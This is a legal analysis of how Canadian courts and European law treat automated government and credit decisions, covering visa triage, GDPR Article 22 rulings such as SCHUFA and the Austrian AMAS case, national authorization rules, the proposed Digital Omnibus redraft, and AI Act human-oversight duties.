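The claim that the tools make no decisions is true only if "decision" means the final outcome. According to IRCC's own AIA, the triage system decides that some applicants are eligible. Ansari complained about the classification, but the rest of the reply deals with refusals. An applicant who asks for reconsideration can dispute an officer's reasons, but she can't point out that the system misclassified her simple file as complex if she doesn't know it did.

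Jagannathan also found no independent review of whether the triage system treats applicants unevenly. In 2022 a parliamentary committee concluded that racial bias had contributed to low approval rates for study permits among French-speaking Africans, which had fallen as low as 27%. That finding is a reason to test any model that IRCC trains on its officers' past decisions, though it concerned different permits and doesn't show that the visa system is biased.

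### Who made the decision, according to the Federal Court

An applicant who thinks a refusal was unlawful can ask the Federal Court for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether the decision was reasonable and the procedure fair. The leading cases on software concern Chinook, a separate tool that IRCC has used since 2018. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* reports that IRCC describes it as an Excel-based tool that displays information from the department's case-management system more conveniently. IRCC says that Chinook contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. Lawyers have objected that officers using it may rely on a summary without reading the full application, and that the resulting refusals are generic.

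In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an officer in Ankara had refused a work permit because he wasn't satisfied that the applicant would leave Canada when it expired. The applicant argued that the decision was based on artificial intelligence, namely the Chinook software. Justice Brown held that the officer, not the software, had made the decision. The decision had to be reasonable and the process fair, whatever tools the officer had used. Fasken's *Aye-Aye to AI* (2023) and an account by CILA, an association of Canadian immigration lawyers, describe the case.

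Other judges agreed. A ruling discussed in Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* cites *Haghshenas* along with *Raja*, *Ardestani* and *Jamali*, all from 2023, for the principle that using Chinook is not a problem in itself. The applicant in that case lost because she had only speculation, not "clear evidence", that Chinook had replaced the officer's role or led the officer to an unfair decision.

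*Kumar* (2024) was another challenge to an officer's use of Chinook. HR Insider's *Is a decision maker's use of AI unfair* concludes from *Kumar* and *Haghshenas* that a fairness argument about AI depends first on whether the software is AI at all. In *Mehrara* (2024), an officer had refused study permit and visa applications, and the issue was how much applicants are entitled to know about the technology. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* sums up the answer as "not much at all".

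To succeed on this ground, an applicant would need evidence about her own case. A spreadsheet that left out a key document might be enough, or a log showing that the officer never opened the file. The department controls that evidence and may not have kept it, in which case she would have to prove what the software did without it. In *Ocran* (2022), according to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision making*, the parties disputed whether the official record was deficient because it contained no Chinook spreadsheets, which IRCC had not kept. The judge dismissed the case on other grounds and left the question open.

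The court's approach still gives applicants some protection, because a judge can set aside a refusal that ignores the evidence, whoever or whatever drafted it. Cassandra Fultz, who works for an immigration firm, told Jagannathan that she often sees refusals whose only stated reason is that the purpose of travel "is not consistent with a temporary stay". She thinks such a refusal fails the Supreme Court's standard for reasonable decisions in *Vavilov*, and that it hardly matters whether software shaped the wording. Court review works well for an applicant with a badly reasoned refusal and the money to challenge it, but it does little about a software fault that affects thousands of files, particularly if the officers who refuse those applications write adequate reasons. *Fair process* (2025), a thesis on IRCC's automated systems, argues that judges can't properly assess fairness or reasonableness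 without understanding the process behind a decision, and calls for more transparency and for rules made in advance.

Better records would help. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, the directive now requires departments to document systems' assessments as well as their decisions, a change proposed in 2024. For visa triage, this could mean recording the tier in which the system placed each application. The requirement may not help with Chinook, which was in use before the directive's April 2020 cut-off and, according to IRCC, makes no assessments. The guide also suggests that failing to follow the directive could count against a department when a judge considers whether its decision was reasonable.

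## When is a decision "solely automated" under GDPR Article 22?

A decision is solely automated under Article 22 if no person had any real influence on it, even if an official signed it. In December 2023, in its first interpretation of the article, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that even a score can count as a solely automated decision if whoever makes the final choice relies on it heavily. Canada's Federal Court attributed visa refusals to the officers who signed them, whatever software they had used, whereas European courts are prepared to examine whether the person who signed had any real influence. They haven't settled how much reliance on a system's output makes a decision solely automated. In a long-running case over an Austrian public body's system for profiling job seekers, courts have ruled both ways.

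### The three conditions

Under Article 22(1), people have a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" if the effects on them are legal or similarly significant. Such processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for example to predict their health, reliability or performance at work. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that Article 22(1) applies only when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and its effects are legal or similarly significant.

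Refusing someone a housing benefit clearly has a legal effect, and is one of the examples in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). The Working Party was a body of national data protection regulators, and its successor endorsed the guidelines when the GDPR took effect. Effects that aren't legal are harder to classify. According to *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, a summary by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, they must be more than trivial and important enough to deserve attention. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human intervention.

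The GDPR doesn't define "decision", so the CJEU had to interpret the word. Of Article 22's conditions, agencies have the most control over whether a decision is based solely on automated processing, because they can always add an official to the process.

### From the French law to the GDPR

The rule goes back to a French law of January 1978 on data processing and civil liberties. The law barred courts from using an automated profile of a person as a basis for any ruling that assessed that person's behaviour. It allowed public agencies and companies to use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. The word "solely" in Article 22 follows the looser rule for agencies and companies.

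Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the idea to every member state. It covered decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of a person, such as creditworthiness or conduct. The French law had been a plain ban, but the directive required member states to grant each person a "right" not to be subject to these decisions. It allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorized by law.

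The GDPR kept the language of rights and both exceptions, and added a third exception for explicit consent. Where an organization relies on a contract or on consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Public agencies usually rely on the exception for decisions that EU or national law authorizes, with suitable safeguards.

### Prohibition or right to object?

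Suppose the housing agency removed its official and let the software send refusals. If Article 22 were only a right to opt out, the agency could do this to everyone and provide an official only for the few who objected. To object, the claimant would first have to find out that software had decided her case, which she couldn't tell from the letter. If Article 22 is a prohibition, the agency needs a legal exception before it sends the first refusal.

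In 2017 the regulators took the second view, reading the article as a ban unless an exception applies, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Article 29 Working Party Guidelines on Automated Decision-Making and Profiling*. Some commentators objected. *Why we're concerned about the WP29's guidelines on machine learning*, a commentary on the site of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complained that the regulators had turned a simple right to opt out into a full prohibition and warned that this could harm many organizations that use these tools at scale.

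The literal wording supported the critics, since a right is normally something its holder chooses to exercise. But the consent exception makes little sense on their reading, because an organization would hardly need explicit consent to make automated decisions if they were lawful until someone objected.

The CJEU agreed with the regulators that Article 22(1) lays down "a prohibition in principle", which can be breached even if nobody invokes it individually. The Court relied on the list of exceptions and on the preamble, which together show when the law allows solely automated decisions. A regulator can therefore act against a system before anyone complains about it, as Austria's did in the job-seeker case. Article 22 still protects only against decisions that meet all three conditions, so an agency can avoid it by giving a person a real role in the decision.

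### When does a person's involvement count?

Under the regulators' guidelines, human oversight must be meaningful and more than a "token gesture". According to Hunton Andrews Kurth, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the individual concerned has added.

The official in the housing case would need the power to overrule the software and grant the benefit. She would also need to understand the software's proposal well enough to question it, and to look at both the tax record and the claimant's account of losing her job. If she only checked that the software applied the income limit correctly, she would assess only part of the data and miss the error, which is in the rest.

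The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines also treat a decision as solely automated if staff routinely apply automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. The test therefore depends on what officials do in practice as well as on their formal powers. This makes it hard to apply from outside, because a regulator who reads only the agency's manual will see that an official has full authority in every case, but not whether officials use it.

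### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that gives banks and other businesses scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. It compares each person with others with similar characteristics, assuming they will behave alike. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

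The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

The Court answered yes, for a score on which others "draw strongly". It reasoned through the three conditions in turn:

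- **Decision.** The preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", so the word is broad enough to cover a calculated probability.
- **Solely automated.** Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question the Wiesbaden court had put already described the calculation as automated.
- **Significant effect.** Wiesbaden had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. The score therefore affected OQ significantly, at the least.

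The Court treated the score as the decision, and no person takes part in calculating it. It considered the bank employee's behaviour only as evidence of the score's effect, and did not examine whether the employee had read OQ's application carefully. A bank therefore cannot keep a case outside Article 22 by adding an employee who nearly always follows the score.

The CJEU reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank were treated as making a decision, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain its scoring. They would require an explanation from the bank if its own decision was solely automated, but the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. OQ could have asked both companies and still not learned why she was refused. Companies could also have easily avoided Article 22 by splitting the work between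 them.

SCHUFA could continue credit scoring after the ruling if one of the exceptions applied. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a provision of German data protection law supplied a valid one. The ruling also didn't set a threshold for "strongly". The case was easy because lenders were found to almost always refuse applicants with low scores, so the ruling gives little guidance on a lender that follows low scores 70% of the time.

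### The Austrian employment service

Public bodies also use scores to prepare decisions. Hamburg's data protection commissioner quickly noted that AI systems often prepare decisions much as credit agencies do, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. Austria's courts have had to apply this comparison to a real system.

In 2016, the Austrian employment service (AMS) began developing AMAS, a system to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work. *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a ruling by Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, sets out the facts. AMAS used ten kinds of data, including age group, sex, education, health limitations, caring duties and career history. From these it calculated the probability that someone would be in work for a certain number of days within a set period, and sorted people into groups with high, medium or low chances. It did not use data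 on motivation, debts, addiction or housing. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, an Austrian news report, adds that the AMS meant to give most support to the middle group.

Advisers would have had to use AMAS from January 2021. They were to discuss the result with the job seeker, record any disagreement and make the final decision about the grouping themselves. The AMS wrote guidelines and ran training so that advisers wouldn't accept the result without question.

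The data protection authority opened an investigation on its own initiative and banned the system in August 2020, before the planned launch. It thought that the AMS lacked a sufficiently specific legal basis and that the system also fell under Article 22. Only internal guidelines gave advisers the final say, and in the authority's view these did not bind the AMS and were not open to outside review. It also argued that with shorter appointments, advisers might routinely adopt the score.

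Austria's Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban that December. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention, and AMS advisers would always intervene. The court treated whether they would really question the score as separate from whether the processing was lawful.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment on 21 December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA. It reasoned that an adviser's final say didn't rule out a solely automated decision, because in SCHUFA too the final decision was made by someone other than the producer of the score. Separating the score from the decision might be only a formality. Guidelines and training could show that advisers wouldn't rely exclusively on AMAS, but the score might still largely determine the grouping.

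Applying SCHUFA to the AMS extends the ruling further than it may first appear. Part of the CJEU's argument concerned information that a bank doesn't have because another company produced the score. The AMS both ran the model and employed the advisers, so it could have explained its own scores. Only the concern about circumvention applies fully to a single agency, and it is at least as serious there, since an agency can create a separate "final decision" by writing one into its procedures.

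The Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back because the lower court hadn't established what else advisers would consider and how much weight they would give it. It did not declare AMAS unlawful, but it noted that the employment service statute contained no provision that met the Article 22 exception for decisions authorized by law. If AMAS proved decisive, the AMS would need another sufficiently clear legal basis.

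On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court found advisers kept full authority and could use additional information to override the system. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the advisers' meaningful authority was central to the judgment. The court allowed no ordinary appeal, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

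The power to override is a weak basis for this result, given what the higher court had held about the final say. The additional information is a better basis, because an adviser who has asked about debts or motivation has something to weigh against the score. But the AMS won based on how the system was meant to operate. The ban had stopped AMAS before its national launch, so nobody could check how often advisers would have departed from the score in routine work.

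The AMS won its case too late to benefit. VOL.AT reports that it had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, losing almost all of an investment of about €2.5 million. AMS head Johannes Kopf said the service would not revive the project. The authority's early action prevented any harm AMAS might have caused job seekers, but it also led to the deletion of a system that a court later found lawful.

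### What must the agency explain?

If a decision falls under Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA didn't settle how much information this requires, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The CJEU answered that question in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), usually called the Dun & Bradstreet case.

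An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. But her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment.

The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company need not disclose its algorithm, but it has to explain the procedure and principles it applied, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Sending a complicated formula would not be enough. One acceptable approach is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator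 can examine the material in private, so a claim of secrecy alone, like SCHUFA's, is no longer enough to withhold it.

If the agency told the housing claimant "with the income you declared, the system would have approved your claim", she would see the mistake and could send proof that she had lost her job. A list of the variables in the fraud model would not show her what had gone wrong.

But the right depends on Article 22 applying, and Austria's highest administrative court reads that requirement strictly. Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), decided on 11 June, concerned a man who had asked a credit agency to explain its scoring. A mail-order company had looked up his score in 2019, and the lower court thought it enough that such scores were generally decisive for the agency's customers. The higher court disagreed because the lower court had identified no actual decision about him, and the possibility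 that somebody had relied on the score was not enough.

This protects agencies from having to explain scores that nobody used. However, people who suspect a score harmed them may need the agency's information to show that anyone relied on it. A court or regulator can investigate, but the person must first persuade it to do so.

### Testing the boundary

A clerk in the housing office might have the full file and the power to grant any claim, yet agree with the software every time. Her agreement alone doesn't prove that the decisions are solely automated, because the software might be right every time. She satisfies the regulators' test if she reads each file, checks doubtful figures and reaches her own view, but if she clicks "confirm" after a glance, she has no actual influence and the decision is solely automated.

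SCHUFA makes the agency's position harder to defend, because the banks' near-total reliance on low scores made the score decisive in that case. An agency with a 100% agreement rate would want evidence that its clerk works independently, such as notes of phone calls to claimants or corrected income figures. The GDPR requires the agency to show that its processing is lawful, so a lack of such evidence should count against the agency.

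A decision is much more clearly solely automated when the clerk sees only the score. She may have unlimited authority to disagree with it, but she has no other information on which to do so. She fails the regulators' requirement to assess all the relevant data, and any decision she makes must draw strongly on the score. Occasional overrides wouldn't help if she chose them at random. The agency could make her involvement real by giving her the file and time to read it. Letting her see the claimant's reply to the proposed refusal would be a start, provided she could check what the claimant told her.

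The hardest case is a score that affects only how long a claimant waits. Suppose the fraud score moves the claim to a slow queue, and an official who never sees the score later decides the claim from scratch. The eventual grant or refusal isn't solely automated, but the placement in the queue may itself be a decision with a significant effect. "Decision" is broad enough to include the placement, and software alone made it, so whether Article 22 applies depends on how the delay affects the claimant. An extra two days would be trivial, but if she waited four months without the benefit and lost her flat, she would have a strong argument that the delay affected her as seriously as a refusal.

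Neither SCHUFA nor the Austrian rulings decide this point. The AMAS litigation helps her somewhat, because the disputed output there was a grouping that affected how much support people received. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof accepted that this could be enough. The court's 2026 ruling would require a finding that the score actually delayed her claim and harmed her. She would have a better case if the queue also affected the result, for instance if officials knew that claims in the slow queue were suspected of fraud and read them with that in mind.

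Legislators are already drafting laws with this boundary in mind. A 2026 German bill on AI in migration administration would let software point staff to contradictory, incomplete or unusual statements in applications. The bill's explanatory text, the Bundesrat's *Drucksache 452/26* (2026), states that staff keep full responsibility for each decision and that the software does not shape it in a binding way. SCHUFA's score wasn't binding either, since the banks were free to ignore it. Under Article 22 as it now stands (the European Commission has proposed a redraft), a court would also have to consider how often flagged applications are refused and what the official did before refusing them.

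## When may a European government decide without a human?

A European government may decide without a human if EU or national law authorizes it and sets suitable safeguards. This exception, in Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR, leaves most of the choices to legislatures. Germany's general rule excludes decisions that call for discretion, France guarantees human review on appeal, the Dutch rule excludes profiling, and Sweden permits automated decisions across its administration. The GDPR expressly guarantees human intervention only where an organization relies on a contract or consent, so a benefit claimant's chance of reaching an official depends heavily on national law. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed rewriting Article 22. Member states' governments restored much of the existing wording in their 2026 drafts, and the European Parliament has not yet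 settled its position.

### What the authorizing law must contain

The exceptions for contracts and consent rarely help an agency that pays benefits. It has no contract with the housing claimant, and her consent would hardly be free if withholding it meant losing her rent money. The agency therefore needs a law that authorises software to issue refusals without a human.

That law must authorize the decision and lay down "suitable measures" to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. An internal manual, like the Austrian employment service's guidelines for its advisers, isn't enough. Under recital 41 of the GDPR's preamble, a minister's regulation can be enough, without an Act of parliament, if the country's constitution allows it and the rule is clear and foreseeable. Some governments may therefore be able to authorize their own automated decisions.

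The GDPR doesn't define the suitable measures that such a law must include. Article 22(3) gives people a right to human intervention under the other two exceptions, but it doesn't mention decisions authorized by law. Read literally, the text would let a legislature authorize automated refusals with other safeguards, such as notice and accuracy checks, without giving the claimant a right to human intervention.

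It has become harder to argue that a law under Article 22(2)(b) need not provide for human intervention. Recital 71 lists human intervention among the safeguards that should apply "in any case". A recital can't create a duty by itself, but the CJEU relied on this one in SCHUFA when it included human intervention in the minimum safeguards for such a law. That case concerned private credit scoring, and the Court didn't have to decide whether to strike down a law for lacking human review. A legislature that omits human review takes a legal risk, though it can still rely on the wording of Article 22(3).

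Even where the right applies, the claimant has to ask for the intervention, normally after the refusal.

If the claim included a disability supplement, the software would be processing health data, a sensitive category. Article 22(4) would then also require either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in both cases.

### Germany: no discretion, and a separate rule for taxes

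Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since January 2017, allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by machine only if another legal provision permits it for that kind of decision and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An authority has discretion when it may choose between outcomes, for instance when it may revoke a licence but doesn't have to. It has a margin of judgement when the law uses an open term, such as a candidate's "suitability", and the courts accept the authority's assessment within limits.

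Section 35a therefore does not authorize any automated decisions by itself. The legislature has to permit them separately in each field, as it did for online vehicle registration. This lets lawmakers consider whether a particular decision is simple enough to automate, but it requires a new provision each time.

Under section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, tax offices may assess tax entirely by computer unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. A taxpayer can create such a reason by writing in the part of the return set aside for further information. Tax offices may also use risk-management software to decide which returns need a closer look. Section 88(5) then requires officials to examine the returns the software selects and a sufficient random sample. Officials must also be able to select cases themselves, and the tax authorities must check regularly that the system works.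 The authorities may not publish details of the system if this could endanger consistent and lawful taxation.

A German housing benefit claim would fall under the code for social benefits, which borrows from the tax model, rather than under either of these rules. Section 31a of its Book X permits a fully automated decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the case. Like the Administrative Procedure Act, it also requires the agency to consider relevant facts that the person supplies and that the automated procedure would miss. If a claimant wrote on her form that she had lost her job in the spring, the agency would have to consider it. But she might not mention it if she didn't know that the tax record still showed the job.

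The ban on automating discretion wouldn't have helped her. Applying an income limit takes no discretion, so Germany considers this sort of decision suitable for automation. The refusal was wrong because it relied on out-of-date income data. Random sampling like the tax offices' is better at finding such errors, since an official who re-examined some of the refusals could discover that the data lag behind job losses. It wouldn't help her directly unless her case was in the sample.

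### France: a person on appeal, and a limit on self-learning systems

France lets agencies automate more decisions but attaches more conditions. The main rule is now Article 47 of the data protection law of January 1978, which the legislature rewrote in 2018 to fit the GDPR. An agency may make an individual administrative decision by algorithm alone, provided that the algorithm doesn't process sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. The decision must state that the agency used an algorithm, and since July 2020 a decision without this statement has been void. The agency must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in terms they can understand, how the algorithm handled their case.

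On request, the agency must also disclose the data it used, their sources, and the parameters and weights it applied to that person. The housing claimant could then see that her income figure came from an old tax record. She could file an administrative appeal, which the agency may not decide by algorithm alone.

More than sixty senators challenged the 2018 reform before the Constitutional Council, which can review a statute before it takes effect. They argued, among other things, that the government would give up its rule-making power to algorithms that set their own rules. The Council upheld the provision in Decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, reasoning that the agency defines the rules and criteria in advance and the algorithm only applies them. It also stressed the safeguards, under which an agency can't use an algorithm as the sole basis for a decision if it can't disclose how the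 algorithm works without revealing a protected secret.

The Council also held that, because an agency must control any algorithm it uses, it may not base a decision solely on one that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation.

An agency could still use machine learning if it trained a model, tested the finished version and kept it fixed while in use. If it retrained the model every three months, as Canada's immigration department does with its visa triage, someone would have to validate each new version. A system that adjusted itself after every case would be unlawful. A fixed model could also be unlawful if it were so complex that the agency couldn't explain its result in detail to the person affected.

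The French rules do well on the record they leave, because the claimant gets both a notice and the means to reconstruct the decision. They do less well on the timing of human review, because the software can refuse everyone and only claimants who appeal reach a person.

### The Netherlands and Sweden: general permissions

Article 40 of the Dutch GDPR Implementing Act, which took effect in May 2018, permits automated decisions that are necessary for a legal duty or a task in the public interest, unless they are based on profiling. A Dutch agency could use it to refuse the housing claim because the recorded income was above the limit, but not because of the claimant's fraud score, which predicts how she is likely to behave. To automate refusals based on the score, the agency would need a more specific law.

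On paper, the Act is stricter with private organizations than with the state. A private body meets the requirement for suitable measures if it guarantees human intervention, a chance to be heard and a way to contest the decision. Administrative bodies must also take suitable measures, but the Act doesn't specify any. Claimants instead have the ordinary objection procedure, in which the agency must reconsider its decision. The Dutch student grant agency had worked this way since 1986, so the Act gave an existing practice a basis in data protection law.

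Sweden's permission is the broadest of the four. Under section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, one official may make a decision alone, several may make it together, or an authority may make it automatically. The section sets no condition about discretion, doesn't exclude profiling and doesn't require a separate law for each field.

The safeguards are in the rest of the Act. A Swedish authority must show a party the relevant material and let them comment before it decides, unless this is obviously unnecessary. If the agency sent the housing claimant the income figure first, she could correct it and avoid the refusal, whereas in France she would probably learn of it only when she asked for an explanation afterwards. The Act also requires authorities to give reasons for decisions with significant effects and to correct obvious errors.

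It is doubtful whether this is enough for Article 22(2)(b). The exception requires a law with suitable measures, and Swedish administrative law does contain measures that can prevent wrong decisions. But a sentence written for every authority can't reflect the risks of any particular decision, and section 28 doesn't require a person to take even the second look at a case. That is hard to reconcile with the minimum safeguards the CJEU listed in SCHUFA.

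### The police rule

The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, rather than the GDPR, applies when the police and other authorities process data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Article 11 of the directive is the counterpart to the GDPR's Article 22. It requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorizes the decision with appropriate safeguards. Unlike Article 22, it has no exception for contracts or consent.

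Article 11 is clearer than Article 22 on human review. The authorizing law must provide "at least the right to obtain human intervention", so a suspect has an express guarantee that a benefit claimant lacks. The article also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin or religion. It does not specify how thorough the intervention must be. Because the article is in a directive, each member state had to write its own version into national law.

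### The Commission's redraft of Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's data protection, cookie and cybersecurity rules. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes the changes as technical amendments that would lower costs for businesses and public administrations while keeping the same standard of fundamental rights. A separate omnibus on the AI Act moved faster, and the EU adopted it on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

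The proposal then went to the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate. The table compares the current article with the redraft and the main Council texts on it.

| | Basic rule | Contract exception | Authorization by law | Express right to human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Article 22 | A person has the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision | The decision must be necessary for the contract | Allowed, with suitable safeguards in the law | Contract and consent only |
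| Commission, November 2025 | A decision may be solely automated "only where" an exception applies | As now, but it doesn't matter whether a person could have decided | Same | Same |
| Council, February 2026 | Redraft deleted, so the current rule stays | Current rule | Current rule | Current rule |
| Council, May 2026 | The person's right returns, followed by the exceptions | The possibility of a human decision doesn't rule out automation | Same | Same |

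The fourth column matters most for a benefits agency. It is the same in every version, so the agency would still need a law with safeguards. None of the drafts goes as far as the United Kingdom's replacement for Article 22, which lets organizations automate most decisions without such a law.

The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (20 February 2026) reproduces the Commission's wording and reasons. The Commission merged the first two paragraphs of Article 22 but left the third, which contains the right to human intervention, unchanged. The third paragraph would therefore have referred to exceptions in a paragraph that no longer contained them. This looks like a drafting slip, but it is awkward because the proposal was meant to make the law clearer.

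### What the Council did with it

The February text deleted the redraft. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-liberties groups, welcomed the deletion and urged negotiators not to reopen the article.

They did reopen it, but more cautiously. The Council of the EU's explanatory note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), records that several delegations wanted a compromise text on Article 22. The Council presidency, the member state chairing the talks, offered one that kept "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions" and the individual's right. The presidency wanted to clarify only the test for contracts.

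A revised version followed on 21 May. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) again opens Article 22 with the person's right and fixes the broken reference, so that the right to human intervention clearly applies to decisions based on contracts or consent. While revising the paragraph, the drafters could have extended that right to decisions authorized by law, as the police directive does, but they kept the old division and left the gap for public bodies. A government defending a law without human review could cite this as a sign that the omission was deliberate, at least if the final regulation keeps it.

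The same text postpones changes to the police directive until after the EU adopts the regulation.

### Legal certainty, or a weaker prohibition?

The Commission's main argument for redrafting Article 22 was legal certainty. It wanted the accompanying recital to make clear that solely automated decisions are allowed when specific conditions are met. But the CJEU had already ruled in 2023 that the article is a prohibition in principle, so the redraft added less certainty than it would have a few years earlier.

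The treatment of contracts would have changed more. If "necessary" meant that only a machine could make the decision, the exception would be almost useless, because a person could make nearly any decision given enough time. The Commission's wording would have settled the point by letting a company automate a decision necessary for a contract even if its staff could make it.

Critics thought this weakened the protection. EDRi's Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, whose views appear in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (Vorniceanu, 2026), argued that the redraft would let companies judge necessity by how they had designed their service. A firm could then justify automated decisions simply because its business model depended on them. The recital includes a limited safeguard. Where several automated methods work equally well, the organization should use the less intrusive one, but it wouldn't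 have to compare them with a decision made by a person.

The critics also objected to the new opening words, which would have turned a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a rule about when organizations may make them. EDRi says this rewrite would weaken the article's structure. Logically, the two versions are close, because "no automated decision unless an exception applies" and "automated decisions only where an exception applies" forbid the same things. An agency with no authorizing law would breach both.

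The change could still matter in court. Judges generally read exceptions to an individual right narrowly, and an agency's lawyer could more easily argue for a generous reading if the article began with what organizations may do. Claimants would also lose the clearest statement that the protection belongs to them. These are reasonable grounds for keeping the old opening, but the complaint about contracts is stronger because it concerns decisions that organizations could automate more easily.

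Most of those decisions are private, such as loans and insurance, but governments make some of them. A city that rents out flats signs contracts with its tenants, so if it used software to choose among applicants, it might rely on the contract exception and need no authorizing law. A rejected applicant would at least have the express right to human intervention. The housing benefit claimant, whose refusal rests on public law, would have only the safeguards her legislature chose to provide.

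### Where the proposal stands

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records that a draft negotiating position went to the member states' ambassadors in June 2026. The governments agreed their position on 21 October and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The May wording of Article 22 was a draft, and the governments may have changed it before then.

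Member states' public disputes were over cookies and the use of personal data to train AI, not Article 22 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and that Germany had wanted an impact assessment first. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which draws on the privacy group noyb, instead lists Germany as a supporter. Helen McEntee, the Irish minister quoted in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, said the agreement would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights".

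The Council can't adopt the change without Parliament, which decides on an equal footing, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027, and only then can the two sides begin negotiating a final text with the Commission. On that timetable, the current Article 22 will still be law in December 2026 and for some time afterwards.

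Parliament's position is hard to predict. The Paypers, citing noyb, reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, centre-left members have defended the current ones, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. These leanings concern the whole package, and a member who wants fewer cookie banners could still vote to keep Article 22 as it is, or to give people refused a benefit by software the same express right to human intervention as people refused a loan.

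## What does the EU AI Act require of officials who oversee AI?

The AI Act requires agencies to have capable people oversee high-risk systems, but it rarely requires one of them to decide a case. The developer must build the system so that people can understand, overrule and stop it. The agency that uses it must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties apply even when an official makes the final decision, so an agency can't avoid them by giving a person a real role, as it can with Article 22 of the GDPR. But they don't yet protect people claiming benefits or applying for visas, because in July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027.

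### Which government uses are high-risk?

The oversight duties in the Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. The rest have uses listed in Annex III, which can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The table gives the main Annex III entries that concern the state.

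| Area | Listed uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefits and services | Judging eligibility for essential benefits and services; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them | A model that proposes refusing a housing benefit |
| Policing | Assessing the risk that someone will offend or become a victim; evaluating evidence; profiling people during an investigation | A score for a suspect's risk of reoffending |
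| Migration, asylum and borders | Assessing the risk a traveller poses; helping to examine visa, asylum and residence applications | A tool that sorts visa applications by complexity |
| Justice | Helping a court to research facts and law and apply the law to a case | A program that suggests how a statute applies |
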